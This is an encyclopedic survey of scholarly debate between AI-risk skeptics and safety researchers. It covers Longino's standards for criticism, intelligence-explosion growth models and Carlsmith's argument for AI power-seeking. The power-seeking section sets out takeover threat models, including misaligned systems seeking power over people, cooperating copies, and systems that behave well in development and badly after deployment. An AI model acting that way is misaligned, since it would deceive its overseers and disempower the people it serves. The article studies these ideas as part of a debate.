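# Published exchanges between academic AI risk skeptics and safety researchers

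## The dispute and the standards for judging it

Academic skeptics about AI risk hold that the case for catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is weaker than its defenders believe. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for and against this position in journals, working papers, books and long essays, mostly since 2010. The gravest risk they debate is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. No experiment can settle in advance whether AI poses such a risk, so readers deciding how far to trust either side have to look at how well each has tested the other's reasoning. The philosopher of science Helen Longino has proposed four standards that suit this task.

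### The two sides

"Academic skeptic" is used here as a neutral term for a university-based researcher who argues in scholarly work or essays that catastrophic AI risk is poorly supported or overstated. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has written against the ideas that AI will improve itself explosively and that it will seek power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, regard AI as a "normal technology" whose effects depend on diffusion, the spread of a technology into use after its invention. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell questions how far AI systems understand what they process.

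Skeptics question both the evidence for radical AI risks and the attention those risks receive. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) begins with a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, which regretted how readily people dwell on radical long-term outcomes. Thorstad says there is better evidence for problems of bias, opaque systems and distortions of the labor market. He also holds that belief in a coming explosion of machine intelligence helped move charitable money from global health and development to preventing AI catastrophe. If he is right about the evidence, global health and development lost funding to a weakly supported concern.

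Safety researchers, whether in universities, institutes or companies, work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. They worry largely about misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. A mismatch in a weak system is a nuisance, but in a capable one it could endanger everyone if instrumental convergence holds. This is the claim that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, such as power or survival. A capable system with almost any goal might then have reason to take control from people. Many safety researchers add that such a catastrophe would leave no chance to try again, so waiting for conclusive evidence is also a gamble.

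The labels don't sort people into two clearly separate groups. Universities employ both kinds of researcher, and the defenses that Thorstad criticizes at greatest length came from university philosophers. Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come close to human levels of it, but he disputes the growth that would follow. In October 2025 he explained his reasons on Into AI Safety, a podcast about the safety field, in the episode *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, and argued for attending to poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) accepts part of a safety argument. It builds a formal model of the claim that power serves a wide range of goals, and concludes that the claim contains at least some truth but may have limited predictive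 value.

### The exchange in outline

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued at length for the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than any human. This growth would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same faster. Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, defended a similar claim in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and warned that the resulting systems could leave humanity extinct or powerless.

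Thorstad answered some years later with *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where he then worked, issued it as a working paper in November 2022, and the journal *Philosophical Studies* published the finished article online on 10 May 2024. He softened the abstract for the article, changing his description of the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis from "implausible" to "undersupported", which leaves more of the burden of proof with the hypothesis's defenders. In November 2024 he turned to the other main argument for catastrophe with *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), a working paper on mathematical results about when agents seek power.

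The exchanges then became more frequent. "AI 2027", a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI soon takes over AI research, appeared in April 2025. So did "AI as Normal Technology", an essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor expect change over decades. In November 2025 members of the two teams published a joint statement of what they agree on. It includes a definition of strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans at nearly everything. In June 2026 Thorstad released two more papers. One, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), contends that the power-seeking argument needs a strong form of instrumental convergence, which the argument's leading defenses fail to establish.

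*Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper that is roughly half philosophy and half empirical work, defends the singularity hypothesis against its recent philosophical critics. One of its writers posted it for comment on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The gaps between publications have shortened, from eight years between Bostrom's book and Thorstad's working paper to seven months between the two essays of April 2025 and the joint statement.

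### Why objectivity needs critics

Longino, now professor emerita at Stanford, calls her view critical contextual empiricism. She set it out in two books, *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), and in several essays. Her argument begins with a gap between evidence and theory. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), she observes that data often consist of correlations, while the hypotheses researchers draw from them assert causes. Logic alone can't get from one to the other. Researchers close the gap with background assumptions, which are beliefs they must take for granted before evidence can count for or against a hypothesis.

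In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, Longino imagines researchers finding that exposure to a hormone is correlated with a certain behavior. Only people who already assume that hormones regulate such processes would take this as evidence that the hormone causes the behavior. Someone who thought the hormone was a by-product of the behavior could accept every measurement and reject the conclusion.

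So the same observation can support rival hypotheses. Longino's *What's Social about Social Epistemology?* (2021) illustrates this with the Michelson–Morley experiment, a nineteenth-century attempt to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which physicists thought light traveled. Those who believed in the ether could take the interference patterns as evidence that objects moving through it at very high speed contract in the direction of travel. Someone who accepts relativity would expect the same patterns because light has a constant speed and there is no ether. Forecasts about AI depend on assumptions in the same way. A steep rise in what AI systems can do is evidence for an intelligence explosion only if one assumes that the rise will continue at that pace, and the rise itself cannot justify that assumption.

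Some of these assumptions rest on evidence. Others express a preference, a political outlook or the habits of a discipline, and people usually cannot tell which kind they are relying on because they seldom put their assumptions into words. Colleagues will sooner or later object to an odd assumption that only one member of a group holds, but no one in the group objects to an assumption they all share. Longino adds that a shared assumption may even gain strength, since it has persisted in a community whose procedures catch other errors well.

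People who do not share an assumption are the most likely to expose it, and their criticism is what makes a community's results objective in Longino's sense. *On the Social Nature of Objectivity* (Eigi, 2015) distinguishes two senses of objectivity. A claim may be objective because it represents the facts truly, or because the people who accept it relied on criteria that are not subjective or arbitrary. Longino means the second, and she locates it in communities because people working alone cannot be sure of finding their own blind spots. De Toffoli asked her for her most important philosophical idea in *Conversation with Helen Longino* (2025). Longino chose this one, and stressed that people must take up and answer criticism as well as voice it.

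The argument does not guarantee truth, and Longino does not claim that it does. She distinguishes two senses of justification. A view is justified in the narrow sense if it has survived criticism from every perspective inside its community, and in the broad sense if it has also survived criticism from outside. A claim about AI that had satisfied every safety researcher might be justified only in the narrow sense, as might one that had satisfied every skeptic in a philosophy department, so each side can gain from the other's objections.

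### The four standards

Criticism has this effect only where a community is set up to receive it. In *What STS and Philosophy of Science Can Offer Each Other*, Havstad and Brown quote the 1990 version of Longino's account of what this requires. She holds that scientific communities are objective "to the degree" that they satisfy four criteria, so a community can meet them partly, or meet one and fail another. Her clearest short statement of the criteria is in the 1996 essay.

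She first asks for publicly recognized forums, such as journals and conferences, where people can criticize evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning. A field fails this standard if it leaves dissent to private conversations and messages. It also fails, less obviously, if its journals print corrections to the numbers but reject criticism of the premises.

Uptake is a community's response to criticism. Longino requires a community not only to tolerate dissent but to change its beliefs and theories over time in response to the critical discussion within it. By 2002 she had placed a duty on critics as well. Hicks, in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, quotes the passage from *The Fate of Knowledge* in which those who press a line of criticism "must take account of those responses", and notes that Longino faults creationism on such grounds. A safety researcher who never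 answers criticism fails this standard, and so does a skeptic who repeats an objection for years without mentioning the answers to it.

Who has to respond is less clear. Eigi reports two readings, both from the philosopher Justin Biddle. Either most individual members must be open to criticism, or the community as a whole must be, even if some members are not. The communal reading fits the AI dispute better, because a handful of people on each side write most of the replies.

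Longino also requires critics and those they criticize to share publicly recognized standards of evaluation, including the aims of research, background assumptions, rules of method and ethical guidelines. Under these standards, members of a community must attend to criticism that bears on their goals but may leave other criticism unanswered. They may not judge work by private standards or dismiss an objection for unstated reasons. They also may not treat the shared standards as fixed, since these too must withstand criticism.

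The last requirement is equality of intellectual authority. Consensus must come from critical dialogue among all relevant perspectives, not from political or economic power or the exclusion of dissenters. Thompson (2021), in *The Deep Sociality of Science*, states that the power of the people who hold a set of assumptions should not protect it, nor should their lack of power threaten it. Longino later called the equality "tempered". The 1996 essay already gives the reason: the duty to include all relevant perspectives does not give everyone equal authority on every matter, regardless of training or past record. In the AI dispute, neither the wealth of a researcher's company nor a skeptic's title of professor should add weight to their arguments, but knowledge of how the systems work, or of how earlier technologies spread, may count.

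### Uptake without agreement

Two sides can meet all of these standards and still disagree. In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, Longino argues that a community need not give up an assumption merely because a critic has shown that it lacks firm support. The community must do so only when the assumption conflicts with agreed data or with its own values, goals or other assumptions. Otherwise, members should acknowledge that the assumption is open to question and give up any excessive confidence in it. *What's Social about Social Epistemology?* allows that inquiry may lead to a continuing exchange in which people keep revising data, assumptions and hypotheses, rather than to consensus.

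A researcher who reads a criticism, answers its premise with reasons and keeps the original view has therefore given uptake. But Longino describes uptake as "response and change", and a whole field that answered every objection well for thirty years without ever changing its views would be hard to reconcile with that description.

### A scale for replies

Longino supplies no measure of uptake. The scale below is this reference's own device for comparing replies, and it has five grades.

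| Grade | What happens to the criticism | How to recognize it in print |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The other side ignores it | Later work on the same claim never mentions it |
| 1 | A reply cites it only | The critic's name or title appears, with no account of the argument |
| 2 | A reply restates it fairly | The critic would recognize the argument, including the premise under attack |
| 3 | A reply answers its premise | The reply gives reasons or evidence that bear on that premise |
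| 4 | Someone revises a view, or the critic gives a rejoinder | A stated claim changes, or the critic responds to the premises of the reply |

An invented case illustrates the grades. Engineers warn that a dam will fail within twenty years because its cracks have widened steadily since they began measuring them. A geologist objects that the forecast assumes a constant rate, whereas cracks in this type of concrete usually slow down. The grade is 0 if the engineers' next report repeats the warning without mentioning the geologist. It is 1 if a footnote reads "for another view, see the geologist's article," and 2 if a paragraph explains that the forecast depends on a constant rate, which the geologist doubts. It is 3 if the engineers show that water freezing in these cracks every winter has kept the rate from falling. It is 4 if they lengthen their estimate to forty years, or if the geologist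 responds with records showing that those winters were unusually cold.

Suppose instead that the engineers restate the objection accurately and then say how many people live below the dam. Their reply stays at 2 because the geologist never disputed that number, even though it may be the most important fact in the case.

The grades measure engagement, not correctness, so a mistaken answer to the right premise still earns a 3. Uptake is a duty of the community as a whole, so each side is graded on its best reply, even if it also gave careless ones. A 0 counts as a fault only if the criticism bore on the community's professed aims. Grade 4 is also the lowest grade at which an exchange can show reciprocal engagement, a chain of criticism, reply and rejoinder in which each side addresses the other's actual premises. A revision alone does not complete that chain, so the geologist in the example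 has to answer the point about the ice.

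## Whether AI can improve itself explosively

Much of the older case for catastrophe from AI depends on AI improving rapidly. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that, because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that far surpassed people at every such task would design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Chalmers and Bostrom later developed this idea into full arguments. Thorstad contends that both arguments depend on a kind of growth in AI systems' intelligence that neither gives good reason to expect.

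### The growth that the hypothesis requires

Thorstad takes his definition of a singularity hypothesis from a 2012 anthology. Such a hypothesis predicts that a particular quantity will grow at an accelerating rate until it causes a sharp break in human history. In the version he examines, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents.

Growth can accelerate in absolute terms, meaning the number of units a quantity gains in a given time, or in relative terms, meaning the percentage it gains. A quantity that doubles every year, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, gains more units each year but always gains 100 percent. Such exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms, and it may be too slow for an explosion. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take about 20 years.

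Most defenders have therefore assumed hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. The model must have broken down by then, but the steep climb before that date is still a prediction. Bostrom thought it highly likely that the takeoff would last no longer than months or years, and perhaps only minutes, hours or days.

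An intelligence explosion also requires growth that lasts. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model extrapolated the trend to an infinite population by 2026, but the United Nations now expects population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Machine intelligence would have to grow by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) without leveling off in this way. Chalmers considered a machine at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

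### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad gives five reasons to think this growth is unlikely, though he does not call it physically impossible. He then asks whether its defenders have supplied enough evidence to overcome those reasons. The most general reason is that an extraordinary claim starts with a low probability, so it needs strong evidence to be credible, not just a few suggestive considerations.

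He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first and each later one takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research yielded over forty drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s, the same amount yielded less than one. From 1971 to 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

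Thorstad's most relevant case is Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up the pace only by putting far more labor and capital into research. Thorstad doubts that AI researchers would escape this pattern, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

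The third reason is bottlenecks. Suppose that nine-tenths of a process can be sped up and one-tenth cannot. Making the nine-tenths ten times as fast makes the whole process 5.3 times as fast, and making them a thousand times as fast makes it 9.9 times as fast. No improvement to that part can make the whole process more than ten times as fast. AI development includes mining, building factories and generating power, and a single slow step is enough to hold back the rest.

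Physical limits also constrain growth. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, circuits overheat when engineers push too much energy through them, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. Thorstad expects any route to better AI to meet similar obstacles eventually.

The fifth reason is that large increases in computing power may bring much smaller gains in intelligence. Neil Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of oil reservoirs, and found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in each field. Thorstad adds an argument from transistor counts, which rose from 3,500 on the best circuits in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Anyone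 who accepts that figure has to explain what sort of intelligence grew so much, and why more of it would bring a matching ability to design AI.

The chess and Go results depend partly on the choice of scale. Each gain of 400 points on the usual chess scale multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad invites defenders to propose measures that grow exponentially, and the odds of winning would be one. It would still be strange to call a player with ten times the odds ten times as intelligent, so it remains unclear what to measure.

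### His objections to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers's argument rests on a proportionality thesis, that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a system 10 percent better than its designer can always build a successor another 10 percent better, the improvements never get smaller. Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that the two differed rather little in design capacity, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important.

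Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the start of computing, before researchers had used up the easy ideas. A skeptic can agree that proportionality held then but deny that it would hold through a long series of self-improvements. The comparison also conflates intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed what he did.

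Bostrom's argument is more detailed. It treats the speed of progress as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If a system contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence, I, and recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by also assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so a system twice as intelligent takes half as much effort to improve by one unit. The system's contribution to the growth rate is then proportional to I². His figures of 7.5 and 18 months follow if human designers alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months and the system begins by contributing as much effort as they do.

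Bostrom offers several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers could simplify the first computer emulation of a human brain, train systems on more knowledge, or run them on better hardware. Thorstad finds all three plausible but sees no reason to expect an explosion from any of them. He remarks that humanity already has the contents of the Library of Congress, and that this knowledge has brought it only limited progress. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough, or that systems might improve quickly once general reasoning becomes their main source of progress. Thorstad regards these as restatements of the hope that an explosion will happen.

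Bostrom's remaining support is historical. He asks readers to imagine that systems double in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he considers roughly in line with Moore's law and advances in software. If so, recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, must have been falling in inverse proportion to the system's intelligence. Thorstad answers that intelligence did not double along with hardware, and that effort was far from constant because a hardware doubling came to need eighteen times as much research as it once had. He concludes that improvement has been getting harder and that Bostrom's model, with correct inputs, would not produce even exponential growth.

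### A weaker hypothesis

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2025), a philosopher at Rutgers University, announced a reply on 16 July, written with Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought. Davidson had commented on an earlier draft of Thorstad's paper. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, they distinguish a weak from a strong singularity hypothesis. They argue that the weak one is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong one with empirical evidence and a new mathematical model.

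Their abstract describes the singularity hypothesis as a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems can contribute to AI research. This is a much looser claim than the one Thorstad attacked, because it requires neither a constantly rising growth rate nor minds a thousand times more intelligent than ours. The abstract of a talk titled *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme takeoff scenarios highly improbable, but describes it as credible that self-improvement could change AI capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

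Thorstad rejected this move in his October 2025 interview on Into AI Safety, three months after the reply appeared. Without naming a paper, he said people had begun to promote a "weak" hypothesis that AI will grow, though not necessarily at an accelerating rate, and will reach human-level generality without going orders of magnitude beyond it. He did not object to anyone defending that claim, but considered it a different claim that needs its own discussion. He accused its proponents of using the word "weak" to back away from what earlier writers had said, and of citing nobody for their definition.

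Earlier usage was less uniform than Thorstad suggested. Chalmers's *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on his original article, defined a singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence to far above the human level, with each generation of systems creating a more intelligent one. This definition requires superintelligence, as Thorstad maintains, but it does not mention an accelerating rate, and Thorstad's article notes that Chalmers modeled the explosion with exponential growth. In any case, a new claim can still give people reason to worry.

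It is harder to say whether the weak hypothesis is nearly as worrying, a question Thorstad had raised before the reply appeared. His 2024 article lists three hurdles for arguments that don't rely on a singularity. First, slower progress gives competitors and governments time to react, which would make it harder for a single AI system to dominate the world. Second, less powerful systems might be unable to cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad notes that even using every nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of one. Third, if the danger is distant, later generations may be better placed to deal with it. This third hurdle is now weaker, since AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The other two depend on what AI systems could do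 and would want, and growth models can't settle either question.

### When self-improvement accelerates

The model in *Rebooting the Singularity* is semi-endogenous, an economist's term for models in which progress comes from research effort while ideas become harder to find. A minimal model of this kind shows what the two sides disagree about. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed stock of chips, and let S be the amount of research labor. Software then improves at a rate of

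growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much progress increases with labor. If λ is 1, twice the labor yields twice the progress. A lower λ means that researchers partly duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Better software lets the same chips run more of them, so S grows with A. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson use γ for the strength of this link and set it to 1 by default, which means that doubling the effective computing power doubles the number of AI researchers. Replacing S with A^γ gives

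growth rate of A = θ × A^(λγ − β)

As A rises, the growth rate rises if λγ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λγ is smaller. Writers on the subject usually combine λ and β into one number, r = λ/β, as *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* does. Progress then accelerates when γ × r is greater than 1, or when r is greater than 1 if γ is 1. This means that the returns to research effort must exceed the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

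The table gives three cases in which λ and γ are both 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes one year.

| r | β | Length of successive doublings, in years | Time to improve about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1,023 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 | 3.3 years |

In the last row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that the curve reaches infinity after about 3.4 years, even though ideas become harder to find there, as in every other row. Diminishing returns to research therefore cannot rule out an explosion by themselves. Whether one occurs depends on how strong they are compared with the growth in research labor. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns, but he does not make this comparison.

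In Thorstad's evidence on chips, hardware capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, which multiplied it by about three million, while research effort rose eighteen-fold. On a logarithmic scale, output grew about five times as much as input, which corresponds to an r of about 5. The same figures weaken one of his objections to Bostrom. The effort needed for each *doubling* rose eighteen-fold, but Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort needed for each additional *unit*, which fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If intelligence grew in step with hardware, Bostrom's model would still yield hyperbolic growth. Thorstad's objection can succeed only if intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware, as he argues in his fifth reason.

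### Estimates of the returns to research

AI software has its own record of progress, so the r of 5 for chips does not carry over to it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the conventional test is whether algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies this test, using the number of human researchers as the measure of inputs. It finds that software has probably improved faster than inputs have grown, which would put r above 1.

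*Rebooting the Singularity* draws on a 2024 paper by Ege Erdil and colleagues that estimates r for particular kinds of software. When Kirk-Giannini posted *Rebooting* on the effective altruism forum for comment, a reader said that *Rebooting* gave r as 1.51 for linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best use of limited resources, whereas the median in Erdil's table was 1.077. The reader also said that the lower end of a 90 percent confidence interval should be 0.82, not 0.082.

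Kirk-Giannini conceded that the decimal point was wrong and that he had taken a figure from the wrong column. He had meant to use the "naive" estimates, which he trusted more because they come from a simple calculation that depends less on the choice of model. The figure should have been 1.66, not the 1.58 he gave, which was the median from Erdil's more complex model. He did not explain how the reader's figure of 1.077 related to these.

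Both corrections help his case, since they raise the estimate and remove a possibility in which progress would stall almost at once. But the corrected interval, from 0.82 to 2.42, still includes the threshold. Under the table's assumptions, a thousandfold improvement takes about 22 years if r is 0.82, with each doubling taking longer than the one before, and about three years if r is 2.42. These data do not establish whether automated research on software would speed up or slow down.

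Forecasts from Davidson's circle reflect some of this uncertainty. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50 percent, compared with about 65 percent for improvements in chip technology alone and 80 percent for the production of more chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a 60 percent chance of an explosion that would compress more than three years of AI progress, at its current pace, into one. Much of this work comes from a handful of people who share a model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

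The model may also fail in new conditions. AI researchers have to run experiments, which use computing power that a software improvement does not supply. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* considers a formula in which compute has about two-thirds of the weight in research and labor about one-third. On that formula, doubling labor without adding compute raises the total research input by only about 26 percent. The effective returns fall to about a third of their former value, which puts them below 1. The piece also argues that the data on both inputs and outputs are poor. For instance, counting only the researchers at one lab misses what the lab learns from outsiders. It proposes randomizing research teams' compute budgets to find out how much compute they need.

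### Whether copies add up like new hires

The same forum reader also challenged the assumption that γ is 1. Doubling the time that a chatbot spends on a question does not make its answers twice as good, and the reader cited OpenAI's own results, in which accuracy rose linearly while computing power rose exponentially. Copies of an AI system are also all the same, whereas new human researchers bring their own training and ideas to a team.

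Kirk-Giannini answered that accuracy on a single task was the wrong comparison, because a lab would set its copies to work on many tasks at once. He then imagined a talented researcher called Ava and a machine that could duplicate her. The copies would bring no new ideas at first, but they could retrain and think of some. A lab that hired the same number of ordinary engineers would draw from a limited pool, so their average ability would fall as it kept hiring. He admitted that γ need not be exactly 1 but was confident it was close.

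The reader accepted that a few Avas would add up roughly in this way, but replied that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all of her blind spots, whereas science has usually advanced through collaboration and fierce disagreement. The reader also suspected that the paper assumed AI systems would come to resemble a person inside the computer, when their strengths and weaknesses might be very different from a person's.

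The condition is γ × r > 1. If r is 1.66, γ has to exceed only 0.60, so doubling the effective computing power need add only about 52 percent to the research labor. If r is 1.077, γ has to exceed 0.93, and a doubling must add about 90 percent. The reader's doubts would matter little in the first case but could rule out explosive improvement in the second. A lab could reduce the sameness somewhat by training its systems on different data or giving them different specialties, though neither writer estimated how much that would help. Epoch AI likewise expects that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity.

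### Feedback beyond software

A feedback loop too weak to produce explosive growth on its own may be strong enough in combination with others. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in another more productive, and derive a condition under which growth becomes faster than exponential. The version hosted by the National Bureau of Economic Research, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, identifies two channels that can offset diminishing returns, a technological one through the links between research sectors and an economic one in which higher output pays for more research.

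A simplified case with two sectors shows how the technological channel works. Suppose that AI labor equals software quality multiplied by hardware quality, and that r is 0.6 in each sector. Progress in either sector alone would slow down. But when AI labor grows by 10 percent, it supports growth of about 6 percent in both software and hardware, so AI labor can then grow by about 12 percent, and the next round starts from a larger base. In this setup, growth accelerates as long as the two values of r add up to more than 1.

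According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, economic growth explodes if each dollar spent on running AI models eventually returns more than a dollar in output. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic literature, finds that standard growth models predict an explosion once AI can replace human labor in most or all tasks. These results concern output, which could grow vastly without producing a mind far more intelligent than ours. Thorstad distinguishes the economic claims as weaker, and considers them highly contentious but worthy of serious consideration.

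In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that growth toward infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Those models leave out the generation time, which is the time one trip around the feedback loop takes. If a lab needs at least three months to train each new system, doublings cannot shrink toward zero length as they do in the last row of the table. Capability might double in one generation, quadruple in the next and then grow eightfold, which is faster than exponential growth but never becomes infinite. Ord considers this class of growth important and neglected. It would count as an explosion by most people's standards, though not by the hyperbolic standard that Thorstad attributes to most defenders of the hypothesis.

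### How the five reasons stand

No journal appears to have published *Rebooting the Singularity* by December 2026, although Kirk-Giannini wrote it for one. Thorstad does not appear to have answered its growth model in print either. On *Into AI Safety*, he acknowledged that Epoch AI and people at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy had built models against his position, but said he more often saw people retreat to a weak hypothesis or agree that other arguments for AI risk were better. He also said he prefers to respond to peer-reviewed work. That preference may explain why he has not responded to the model, and it would no longer be a reason if a journal published the paper.

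The difficulty of finding new ideas is the one of his five reasons that has been answered most fully. The growth models already include it, and his own example, computer chips, meets their condition for explosive growth. A skeptic would now need evidence that r is below 1 for AI research to restore the objection. The corrected figures are consistent with an r below 1 but don't establish it.

The bottleneck argument still counts heavily against the strong hypothesis but much less against the weak one. If one-tenth of AI research cannot be sped up, the whole process can still run almost ten times as fast, and Davidson and Houlden's forecast of three years' progress in one year requires only a threefold speed-up. A shortage of computing power for experiments, however, could make the bottleneck much tighter. *Estimating the Substitutability Between Compute and Cognitive Labor* tries to measure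 how tight it is using data on AI research firms, but the results depend on how the model is specified and leave the question open.

Physical limits have a similar effect, because software cannot become more efficient forever. A feedback loop confined to software needs no new factories, which answers only part of Thorstad's point. Davidson and Houlden accept that efficiency has limits, and count the distance to them as one of three factors that determine how far an explosion would go. The weak hypothesis requires room for a few years' worth of progress, while the strong one requires room for intelligence to grow by several orders of magnitude.

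Intelligence grows slowly with computing power, but Kirk-Giannini and Davidson can avoid this problem by counting researchers instead. A million copies of a competent AI researcher could do a great deal of research even if none was more intelligent than the original. This argument works only to the extent that the copies' work adds up, and it explains fast research better than it explains the godlike minds that are supposed to result. Thorstad's question about the 33 million, which concerns those minds, is still unanswered.

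A few years of unusually fast progress is a much less extraordinary prediction than a thousandfold rise in intelligence, so his demand for extraordinary evidence applies less to it. The estimates of r provide some support for this weaker hypothesis. As evidence for the strong hypothesis, they have the same fault he found in Chalmers's example of Turing. They describe returns to research over a limited stretch of history, mostly with human researchers, but the strong hypothesis requires r to stay above 1 through many rounds of improvement that no one has observed.

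## Whether AI agents would seek power over people

An AI system could become very capable, quickly or slowly, without having motives that endanger people. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe therefore depends on a claim about AI systems' motives as well as one about how fast they improve. People who make this argument usually rely on instrumental convergence to claim that capable AI agents (systems that have goals and act to achieve them) would tend to seek power.

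### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a leading version of the argument in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He restated it in a 2025 chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, a volume that Thorstad co-edited. Thorstad works from the later version and adds the labels. By 2070, Carlsmith argues:

1. Possibility: it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
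2. Incentives: people will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty: aligned systems of this kind will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Power-seeking: some of these misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. Disempowerment: the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

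Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so their probabilities can be multiplied. If each had an 80 percent chance given the earlier ones, the conclusion would have a chance of about 26 percent. Someone can therefore find every premise likely and still expect no catastrophe, though few people would ignore a risk of that size. Carlsmith's own estimate is above 10 percent, according to a survey of the field by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), *Artificial Intelligence*. Kirk-Giannini later defended the singularity hypothesis with Davidson.

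The survey also gives reasons for the premises. AI systems might gain power because they are far better than people at tasks such as developing weapons or spreading misinformation. Software is easy to copy, so a huge number of merely competent systems might gain power by cooperating. People might also hand power to AI systems, as an army would by letting them control its drones. Companies and governments might deploy dangerous systems because they are competing with one another, or because a system behaves well in development and badly only after deployment.

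Thorstad focuses on the claims that alignment is difficult and that misaligned systems would seek power, because defenders use instrumental convergence to support both. Power serves many goals, so they expect misaligned systems to seek it. They also expect alignment to be difficult because useful goals that power would not serve are hard to find.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad splits Bostrom's 2012 statement of instrumental convergence into two claims. The first, Goal Realization, is that certain things, such as power, would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Bostrom infers the second from the first, but Thorstad objects that agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. He has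 many uses for money, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

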